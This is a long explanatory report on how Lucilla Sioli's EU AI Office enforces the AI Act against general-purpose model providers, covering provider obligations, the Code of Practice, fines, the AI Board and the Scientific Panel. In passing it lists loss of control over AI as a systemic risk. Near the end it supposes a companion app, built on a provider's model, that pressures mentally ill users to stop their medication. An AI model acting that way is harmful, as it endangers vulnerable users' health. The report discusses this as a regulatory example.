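# Lucilla Sioli's approach to enforcing the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models

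## Who is Lucilla Sioli, and what must AI companies do under the rules her office enforces?

Lucilla Sioli is an economist and European Commission official who has led the EU AI Office since June 2024. The Office supervises the companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Commission and the member states share enforcement of the law, in what *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls a hybrid model. However, the AI Office is the sole competent authority in the EU for general-purpose models, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026).

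Sioli has two doctorates in economics, one from the University of Southampton and one from the Catholic University of Milan, and has worked for the Commission since 1997. Before she took over the AI Office, she was director for AI and digital industry in DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. According to the biography in ISES Global's *Lucilla Sioli*, that post covered the AI Act, the Chips Act (the EU's semiconductor law) and support for research in microelectronics, photonics and robotics. She came to enforcement from industrial policy and had worked on the AI Act while it was still a proposal.

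The Commission announced her appointment on 29 May 2024, with effect from 16 June. Kroet (2024) reported in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* that the new Office was a restructuring of an existing Commission unit and that some of its senior staff came from that unit. Kilian Gross, who had coordinated AI policy at DG CONNECT, became head of the regulatory unit, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024).

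A 2026 conference programme from EBSummits lists Sioli as director of the Office. Nothing dated December 2026 confirms that she still holds the post, but there is no public sign of a successor.

### Promoting AI and policing it

The European Commission created the AI Office by decision in January 2024 as part of DG CONNECT, not as an independent agency. The office enforces the AI Act and helps Europe develop and use more AI. Much of the office works on the second task. In *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*, an August 2025 interview with Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Sioli said that "at least three, four units out of six" work on innovation policy and research funding.

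The office's organisation chart matches her count. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists one unit for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety. The other four units deal with robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health. The main innovation projects Sioli described to CSIS are "AI factories", public supercomputing centres that universities and start-ups can use for free, and "gigafactories", much larger centres for training the most advanced models, which private companies would mostly run.

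Sioli sees no conflict between the two jobs, calling innovation policy and trust policy "two sides of the same coin". She argues that Europe gains from AI only if businesses and citizens use it, that they will use it only if they trust it, and that rules are how the EU earns that trust. She concludes that "there is no tradeoff between innovation and regulation". She paired the same aims a month before the interview in the abstract of *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, which describes the Office's policies as meant to ensure "safety, accountability, and innovation".

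AI companies have repeatedly argued that the law slows innovation and makes them spend money on lawyers instead of engineers, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Bertuzzi added that some advanced models might reach Europe a few weeks later than other markets.

When Caroli asked whether regulation holds Europe back, Sioli blamed the fragmented European market. Employment rules and capital markets still differ across 27 member states, which makes it hard for a young company to grow. The biggest online platforms are mostly American, and they already have the cloud computing and data that AI developers need. She also defended the design of the Act, which by her estimate leaves 90 percent of the AI market unregulated, exempts research and development, and replaces what might have been 27 national laws. She cited more than 76 expressions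 of interest in building gigafactories as evidence that investors are not put off.

Sioli's point about 27 national laws is persuasive, and American companies now make the same complaint about state laws at home. But the 90 percent figure concerns applications of AI, so it does little to reassure the companies that the AI Office supervises, because the Act has obligations for every provider of a general-purpose model. Companies that came forward for the gigafactories were responding to an offer of public money, so their interest is weak evidence of what they think of the AI Act. Sioli's whole argument depends on the Act raising trust and trust raising adoption, but she gave CSIS no figures to show either effect. In August 2025 it was probably too early for anyone to have measured them.

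Another objection concerns the AI Office more than the law. The Office promotes the industry it regulates, which gives it a reason to go easy on AI companies. The classic example of this conflict is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress broke it up in 1974, in part for that reason. Mistral, a French company, is one of Europe's best hopes for a leading AI company of its own. The Office exists to encourage such companies, but it must also supervise Mistral as a provider. Public criticism of the Office has focused more on its limited resources, and its double role has drawn little comment.

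Sioli's "two sides of the same coin" argument does not really resolve this. She may be right that good rules help the industry in the long run, but in a particular case a restriction could still reduce investment in Europe or keep a popular model off the market, and someone would have to decide whether to impose it. A better reply is that regulation and safety have their own units, and that the Act gives the power to fine providers to the Commission as a whole, so the director does not decide alone. However, the staff who do both jobs report to the same director.

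### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act was originally meant to regulate only applications of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The launch of ChatGPT in 2022 persuaded lawmakers to cover the underlying models as well, as Bertuzzi recounts. The Act defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model probably qualifies if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it.

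Providers of a smaller group of models, called GPAI models with systemic risk, have extra obligations. These models are so capable that they could do large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines. A provider may argue that its model does not pose such risks despite exceeding this threshold, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below it.

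Training compute is a crude measure of danger, since a developer with better methods can build an equally capable model with less compute. But a company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main kinds of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights. People disagree about how to rank them. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Bertuzzi that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cyberattacks and loss of control.

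### What providers must do

The Act calls the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market its provider. Under Article 53, every provider of a GPAI model must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including how it trained and tested it, for the AI Office and national authorities to request, and give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
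- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of having their work used for AI training;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip most of the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

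Sioli considers the copyright duty important in itself. When CSIS asked her about China's plans for global AI governance, she said that responsible AI includes protecting personal data and respecting copyright, as well as making sure a model is safe from, for instance, "biological or nuclear impacts". She wanted data protection and copyright on the international agenda.

Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk have further duties under Articles 52 and 55. They must:

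- notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the computing threshold, or once they know that it will;
- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks they find;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion.

Providers must notify the European Commission "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models", according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Office can therefore learn of a model while its developer is still training it.

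These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the obligations took effect.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states most of these duties in a sentence or two each, without explaining what makes a risk assessment adequate or how a company should respect copyright when it collects text from the web. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies that detail. The Code is voluntary, and providers that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

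Independent experts wrote the Code, among them Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI. Sioli told CSIS that the Commission had appointed 17 experts, while Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) puts the number at 13. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the work on safety say the Commission had appointed them nine months earlier. The experts divided the work among groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance, and revised their drafts after outside comments. AI companies also took part, so they had a say in the standard by which the Office now judges them. Sioli counts their involvement in the Code's favour, because the signatories already know what is in it.

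The experts finished on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* sets out the three chapters.

The transparency chapter consists mainly of a form on which a provider records the information the Act requires. Under the copyright chapter, a provider promises, among other things, to obey machine-readable instructions excluding web crawlers and to give rights holders a way to complain. Both chapters are for all providers.

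The safety and security chapter is much longer and applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Each company first writes a framework explaining how it will manage systemic risk. For each model, it then identifies the risks, estimates how serious they are, and decides whether they are acceptable with its safeguards in place. It reports the results to the AI Office, normally by the time the model reaches the market. The chapter also sets deadlines for the incident reports that the Act requires without "undue delay". For example, a first report on an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure is due within two days.

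Even the Code leaves a good deal open. Commitment 8 covers who inside a company answers for systemic risk. A signatory must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It must give the people in those roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk in the company. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code appeared, the European Commission devoted a report to this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The report still treats the commitment's meaning as a question, which it addresses with legal analysis, comparisons with other safety-critical industries and a checklist.

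On 1 August 2025 the European Commission and the AI Board, which brings together representatives of the member states, confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Sioli said later that month that more than 25 companies had signed. The Commission now lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier copy of the list included at least one small firm, Accexible, that is no longer there. The number of signatories is a poor measure of safety, since the safety chapter doesn't affect most small providers in practice. Coverage matters most among the few companies at the frontier, where it is good but incomplete.

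Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the Code, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright obligations. The company said it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta did not sign any of the Code, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either.

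Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Meta's refusal suggests that a large American company could decline. But Meta is still bound by the Act, and has to satisfy the AI Office that it complies in some other way.

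## How does Sioli want to deal with providers, and when can she use force?

Sioli wants to supervise AI companies mainly by talking to them. She gave her fullest public account of this in the August 2025 interview with CSIS, when Laura Caroli asked whether the Commission would trust companies more if they signed the Code of Practice. Sioli answered that signing shows that a company is willing to comply, and that this creates "a certain trust that goes in both directions". Signing also saves her staff work, because they can use the Code, which she compared to a checklist, to see whether a company is meeting its obligations.

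When a company doesn't sign, Sioli's staff "will have to ask more questions" about how it complies. She called this "a different kind of dialogue and conversation", in which her staff have more information to process, and insisted that it was not "anything particularly unfriendly".

Caroli had also asked whether signatories would be freer to carry out the measures internally, and Sioli did not confirm that they would be. She did not mention fines when she explained what happens to companies that don't sign the Code, possibly because the Commission could not yet impose any.

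Her other appearances add little about dialogue. In February 2025 the Institute of International and European Affairs, an Irish think tank, released her talk *Enforcing the Artificial Intelligence Act*. According to the institute's notice, she concentrated on how the AI Office can help regulators in different sectors and countries work together. The abstract of her July 2025 keynote to machine-learning researchers lists a public tender to build "evaluation and enforcement capacity" and a network of evaluators, so she was also preparing to test what companies told her.

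In Luxembourg in January 2026, Sioli acknowledged that companies and critics outside Europe disliked the Act, and repeated her argument that people need rules to trust AI. ITnation's *The EU AI Act, unpacked* (2026) reports nothing from her about dialogue or fines. Her reputation for preferring dialogue therefore rests largely on one interview, which she gave when she had no other tool.

### Two kinds of dialogue

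The AI Office has since committed to the same approach in writing. In an FAQ about the powers that began in August 2026, the European Commission said the Office views "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and clarifying questions. The Office had already been holding these informal exchanges with providers for a year. It planned to continue and perhaps intensify them after 2 August, and to use its formal powers where dialogue was "not sufficient".

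Those words are the Office's, but they are close to what Sioli told CSIS. The Office also explained what would follow if talking failed, which she did not. An unnamed Commission official likewise promised "constructive dialogue" with providers, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

The Act has its own version, called a structured dialogue, which the AI Office can open before the Commission uses certain formal powers. The articles on those powers do not mention technical compliance dialogues. If a company promises to improve during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make some of those promises legally binding, but the Act has no such procedure for promises made in an informal exchange.

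### From a question to a recall

Suppose a company says its new model gives no useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and the AI Office doubts it. The Office can raise the matter informally. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the Commission can send a request for information.

Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission may demand the documentation the provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. In this case it would probably ask for test results and the reasoning behind the company's risk assessment. Under the same article, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

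If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. Article 92 of the AI Act also permits evaluations to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a formal warning from the Scientific Panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It may also require access to the model, including its source code, through an API (an interface that other software uses to reach the model) or other technical means.

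Under Article 93, the Commission may ask any provider to meet its documentation and copyright duties. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission may also ask for measures to reduce it. Its most drastic option is to ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These are all requests under the Act, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

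Before each of these three steps, the AI Office "may initiate a structured dialogue" with the provider, but it does not have to. The Commission can send a request for information without warning. Sioli's preference for dialogue is thus a policy, and she or a successor could drop it without changing the law.

A structured dialogue can also end a case. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission may then make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The company in the example might offer to add safeguards and repeat its tests before each release. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

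The Commission has more freedom in using its three powers than Christoph implies by describing them as designed to escalate in sequence. The AI Office can investigate a systemic risk without first sending a request for information. The only explicit condition for restricting or withdrawing a model is that this be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also fine a provider for breaking the rules without having used its other powers, as long as it first gives the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond.

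### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €400 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, or 3.75 percent of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion.

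The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for a provider that breaks its obligations, ignores a request for information, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a required measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such limit.

To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. In setting the amount, it considers how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. It must also take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. Signing the Code may therefore earn goodwill and also reduce a fine, though the Act does not specify by how much. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

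The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the regulation that governs how the Commission gets access to models, opens and closes proceedings, and lets companies see the case file. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. It also sets time limits for imposing fines, which the Commission justified on grounds of legal certainty.

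### Three "grace periods"

Companies, officials and journalists have used "grace period" for three different things.

| | Who benefits | What it means | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year without powers | Every provider | The obligations apply, but the Commission cannot enforce them | 2 August 2026 |
| Leniency for signatories | Companies that signed the Code | The AI Office treats incomplete implementation of the Code as good faith | 2 August 2026 |
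| Extra time for older models | Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Those models do not yet have to comply | 2 August 2027 |

The year without powers arises because Article 113 staggers the start of the Act. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* (ai-act-law.eu) sets a general start date of 2 August 2026, with exceptions. Chapter V, which contains the obligations for general-purpose models, starts a year earlier, in August 2025. Every formal means of enforcing those obligations starts on the general date. Articles 91 to 93 are in Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions, and Article 113 excludes Article 101 from the early start given to the rest of Chapter XII.

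It is less clear how the leniency for signatories came about. On 27 June 2025 Google asked a member of Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's staff about a grace period, because the Code and the Commission's guidelines would appear only days before the rules applied. Kroet (2025) reported in *Commission mulls offering companies signing AI Code compliance grace period* that the Commission was considering a grace period for companies that signed the Code. On the day the Code came out, a source told Euronews (2025) that signatories would not have to comply fully by 2 August.

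Luca Bertuzzi, who covers AI policy for the news service MLex, told Jahangir (2025) in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* that the Commission first proposed the leniency in private meetings with AI companies and admitted it only after the press found out. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *What a grace period for AI companies means* that the Commission had initially denied that any grace period existed. He thought the offer might have helped persuade OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral to sign.

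The public version of the offer is in the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If signatories did not fully implement the Code at once, the AI Office would assume that they were acting "in good faith" and work with them towards full compliance. This is narrower than an exemption from the Act, because it concerns only commitments under the Code. Nobody could enforce the Act that year, so signatories mainly gained an assurance that the Office would not hold a slow start against them.

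Bertuzzi attributes the private offer to the Commission, not to Sioli. But it reflects badly on the kind of trust she described, because it may have increased trust between the Office and the companies while copyright holders and companies outside the talks learned of the terms from the press. Bertuzzi also described harsher consequences than Sioli did for companies that refused. In his paraphrase, the Commission's message was that they would go on a "bad guys list".

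The extra time for older models comes from Article 111 of the Act, not the Code. Sioli mentioned it to CSIS. Bertuzzi pointed out to Jahangir that it was unclear whether a model would lose the extra time after a significant update. The extra time matters less with each new release, because AI companies often replace their leading models.

### Could the Commission have acted sooner?

Bertuzzi told Jahangir that the Commission could start sending requests for information in September 2025, build a case, and launch a full investigation as soon as its enforcement powers began. If he meant formal requests under Article 91, he was wrong, because under Article 113 that power did not exist until August 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025) had reached this conclusion four months earlier. It also noted that the confusion likely came from earlier Commission guidelines, which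 said that the rules on enforcement and penalties would apply from August 2025.

But Bertuzzi was right that the AI Office could gather information early, though it could not punish a company for refusing. Providers already had to hand over their technical documentation on request. The Commission also expected them to "informally collaborate" with its technical staff, according to a summary in Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

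It is less clear whether the Commission can now fine a company for what it did during that year. The obligations were already binding, and nothing in Article 101 limits fines to later infringements. A company would argue that a penalty cannot apply to conduct from before it took effect, which is a basic principle of EU law.

The Commission's case for a fine is strongest where an infringement continued after the Commission gained the power to impose one. This would apply to a company that should have published a training summary in October 2025 and still had not done so in September 2026. If the company had published the summary in June 2026, a fine would be much harder to defend. A signatory could also point to the Commission's promise to assume good faith.

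Lawyers and journalists have disagreed mainly about when investigations could begin, not about whether fines imposed after August 2026 could cover earlier conduct. Bertuzzi's scenario assumes that evidence from the first year would be useful later. Simmons & Simmons disputed that regulators could investigate or impose penalties before August 2026, but did not discuss later fines for earlier conduct. In its FAQ, the Commission promises full enforcement "from 2 August 2026 onwards", which does not settle the question, and no EU court has ruled on it.

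### Candour or delay?

Sioli's approach depends on companies telling her staff things they might prefer to keep to themselves. Some have good reasons to share this information, as they may want guidance before a release or hope that openness will count in their favour later. But during the year when the Commission had no enforcement powers, companies risked no immediate penalty for vague answers, and admitting a weakness might have drawn attention to it just before the Commission could impose fines.

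The best available evidence suggests that the larger companies held back. In March 2026, an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but that larger ones were hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The larger companies were therefore slow to do something the law already required, despite the Office's friendly approach.

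This is one unnamed official's impression, without figures or company names. The delay also has other possible explanations. Bertuzzi told Jahangir in 2025 that even a summary of training data could expose a company to lawsuits from copyright holders and investigations by data protection authorities. Also, summaries for older models are not due until 2027. The AI Office says it has received information and used the dialogues to improve how providers handle systemic risk, but its FAQ gives no example of a company that changed its practices as a result.

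Christoph worries that dialogue will produce "vague assurances" and that companies will conclude that the Office is unwilling to confront them. He points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Within months of its rules taking effect for the largest platforms, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X. The Commission imposed no fines in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw it demanding information.

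Several outside groups wanted the AI Office to follow that example. Before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, researchers and civil society organisations urged it in a letter to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told The Next Web that companies should act before harm occurs, not only correct it afterwards.

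The best practical argument for Sioli's approach is the Office's small staff. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 34 people in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. They cannot evaluate every model in depth, and a company that explains its own tests saves them a lot of work. Touzet instead concluded from the small numbers that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

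Christoph suggests routinely sending requests for information to every signatory. This could fit Sioli's approach, because companies that all get the same request have no reason to take it as an accusation, and the informal conversations can continue alongside. The answers would also be more reliable, because a company that misleads the Commission when answering a formal request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its turnover.

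## What do the AI Board, national authorities and the Scientific Panel contribute?

Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce the rules on GPAI models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office, so no national regulator can use those rules to fine OpenAI or Mistral. Member states advise the Office through the AI Board, and outside scientists advise it through the Scientific Panel. National authorities supervise many of the products that companies build on the models, so they may be the first to notice a problem with a model.

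Sioli has said little in public about these bodies. Her 2025 talk on cooperation between regulators comes closest, but the IIEA's notice of it does not include what she proposed. The AI Board met a few weeks after the IIEA released the talk, and the minutes of that meeting give a better idea of what national governments wanted from her Office.

### The AI Board

The Board has one representative from each member state. Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and the European Data Protection Supervisor (the EU's own privacy regulator) attend as observers. Moldova also became an observer in June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. The AI Office attends without a vote and serves as the Board's secretariat, so the officials the Board advises also organise its meetings.

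The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites researchers who describe the Board's tasks as limited to advice and coordination. The Board's most important contribution on GPAI so far came in August 2025, when it and the Commission found the Code of Practice adequate. In July 2026 they did the same for a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

The Board also has a small role in individual cases. The AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model. Under Article 90, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Office must inform the Board before acting on a qualified alert, and must tell it about any evaluation, corrective measure or request for information. But the Board cannot veto any of these steps, and the Office can request information without consulting it.

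Giving member states a veto would have been risky. France, for example, might have been reluctant to approve an evaluation of Mistral, and other governments might have traded their votes. But member states have no formal way to stop the Commission, or to make it act, if they think it is handling a provider badly.

Several AI Board members asked in March 2025 for more consultation and more time to respond, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025). Members also said they lacked resources, had trouble finding technical experts and wanted a more coordinated approach to penalties. After a briefing from the Office's AI safety team, they showed "keen interest" in working with it more closely. The Office invited the Board and its GPAI steering group to a briefing on the third draft of the Code ten days later.

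The minutes rarely record which country took which position. At the same meeting, the Board agreed that members who want their position on record must say so when they speak. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any government has pressed the Office to be tougher or gentler with a particular company.

The Board met four times in 2026. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, the agenda for its September meeting, the first since the Commission gained its enforcement powers, included enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that on 18 November members reviewed incidents and the use of AI to automate AI research, and also heard about industrial AI, small businesses and road tests of autonomous vehicles.

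At that meeting the Board endorsed new rules under which its members will elect a chair for two years. Until now the chair has changed every six months, beginning with Hungary, Poland and Denmark. The Board's original rules, published by the European Commission (2024), required it to choose a new method by January 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* that governments could not agree on one in time. Cyprus and then Ireland therefore continued the rotation. The first meeting under the new rules should take place in March 2027.

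A chair serving two years could follow a case from the first request for information to a fine, a process that might well take more than six months. The change does not give the Board any new power over the Commission.

### National authorities and the AI Omnibus

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is roughly the finished product people use. If a small company builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model, OpenAI is the provider of the model and the small company is the provider of the system. Since August 2026, supervision has worked as follows.

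| What needs supervision | Example | Who supervises it |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI model | The model behind ChatGPT | AI Office |
| AI system from the model's own provider, or from the same corporate group | ChatGPT | AI Office |
| AI system in a very large online platform or search engine | An assistant inside a major social network | AI Office |
| Most AI systems built on another company's model | A small company's recruitment tool | National authorities |
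| AI system that an EU institution uses | A translation tool in the European Parliament | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The second and third rows reflect changes made by the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The original Act let the AI Office supervise a product if the same company had developed both the product and its model. The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising these products, and extended that responsibility to products and models from companies in the same group and to AI systems in the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some cases, particularly where a specialised regulator already supervises the sector, according to a European Parliament summary.

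With these changes, one regulator can examine ChatGPT and its model together, and OpenAI does not have to deal with 27 authorities about the same product. The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives as another reason that member states' delays in setting up their own supervision, together with late technical standards, had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The disadvantages are that a small Office has more to do, and that a national regulator dissatisfied with the Office's handling of a big platform can no longer step in under the AI Act.

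National authorities can inspect the documentation, data sets and source code of the products left to them, order corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Anyone who believes that a company has broken the Act can complain to them. For now they mainly enforce the Act's bans on certain harmful practices and its transparency rules, because the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products to August 2028.

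Many countries have been slow to set up these authorities. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to designate a market surveillance authority, which polices products, and a notifying authority, which oversees the organisations that certify them. The Future of Life Institute published the latest available count on 17 June 2026:

- Nine member states had designated both: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia.
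- Twelve had done part of the work, for example by drafting a law or naming one of the two authorities. They included France, Germany, Poland and Spain.
- Six had designated neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

Some governments have probably finished since then. The lower house of Poland's parliament, for example, had passed its law six days before the count. But when the European Commission's own enforcement powers began in August, it was still reminding member states to designate authorities and give them enough resources. It can open infringement proceedings against those that do not.

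Sioli has defended the Act as a replacement for what might have been 27 national laws. But for products built on another company's model, the single set of rules is still enforced by national authorities in 27 countries, some of which may not have been set up yet. The delay in setting them up also hurts the AI Office, even though it supervises the models itself, because complaints to national authorities would give it evidence, with little effort, of how models fail in everyday use.

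Under Article 88, as adopted in 2024, a national authority that traces a problem to a GPAI model can ask the Commission to use its powers over the provider where this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work. Article 75 of the original Act is narrower. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to get that information. The Office then has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant. Article 75 requests will matter more once the high-risk rules apply.

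### The Scientific Panel

The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve for two years and can be reappointed. No country can have more than three members, and at least 80 percent must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland. Ten members come from elsewhere, including Canada, China and the United States. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

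Panel members may not have conflicts of interest with AI providers and may not seek or take instructions from anyone, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Each must publish a declaration of interests. These rules are hard to apply because many of the best-informed people in the field have worked for or with the leading companies. Miles Brundage, for instance, used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models before release. A panel without such people would know much less about the most advanced models, so the public declarations are a reasonable compromise.

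Two other members have close ties to the Commission's work. Yoshua Bengio helped write the Code of Practice that the AI Office now applies. Alessandro Abate appears on the Commission's list of members, last updated in November 2026, although the Office has appointed him as its Lead Scientific Adviser. It is hard to see how he could be independent of the Office while advising it from inside.

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert. Suppose several members suspect that a new model makes serious cyberattacks much easier. If they need more evidence, a third of the panel can authorise one member to ask the Commission to demand information from the provider. The AI Office may refuse the request.

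A simple majority of the Scientific Panel must approve an alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 members take part. The panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or that it is a GPAI model with systemic risk. This is a lower standard than the Commission must meet before it can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk. The alert must give the panel's reasons, describe the relevant facts and identify the provider's point of contact.

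After an alert from the Scientific Panel, the AI Office informs the Board. The Commission may request information, evaluate the model itself or appoint panel members to do so, and designate the model as one with systemic risk, but it does not have to do any of this. An alert matters most when the Office is reluctant to act, because ignoring a formal warning from its own experts would be embarrassing if the warning became public.

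### Ten months without a panel

The Commission had planned to use alerts much earlier. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts to monitor models during the year before its enforcement powers began. The Commission believed that the AI Office could act on alerts from August 2025, and the arrangement was meant to encourage companies to sign the Code.

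But the Commission accepted applications to the panel until 14 September 2025 and took almost nine more months to appoint anyone. For ten of the twelve months, there were no experts to issue an alert, so any company that signed the Code partly because it feared an alert had overestimated the risk.

The legal basis was also weak. Article 90 is in the same chapter of the Act as the powers to demand information and evaluate models, so it took effect with them in August 2026. The best argument for the Commission's view is that the chapter on GPAI models, which applied a year earlier, lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk after a qualified alert. But the Commission can also do this on its own initiative. Without a panel, the Office therefore lacked expert advice and an outside warning system, but it kept all its legal powers.

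The panel does not seem to have issued any alert since its appointment. The Commission had announced none by early December 2026, and its account of the panel's 23 November meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, does not mention one. The panel could have adopted an alert in private, but its public work so far has consisted of advice. It held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October and later contributed questions to the Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Since the Office was already asking questions, the panel had less reason to push it to act with an alert.

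### A dangerous companion app

Suppose a small Danish company sells a companion app built on an American company's model. The app pressures people with serious mental illnesses to stop taking their medication. A user's sister complains to the Danish Agency for Digital Government, which coordinates market surveillance in Denmark.

The Danish authorities can deal with the app themselves. The Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways, and authorities can already enforce that ban. They inspect the app and order the company to correct it. But they also find that two other apps built on the same model behave the same way, so the fault probably lies in the model.

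The Danish authorities have no power under the GPAI rules to make the American company change its model. They can ask the Commission to use its own powers, but the Commission does not have to act on their request. The Danish company can also report the provider through a channel that the AI Office runs for businesses that build on other companies' models.

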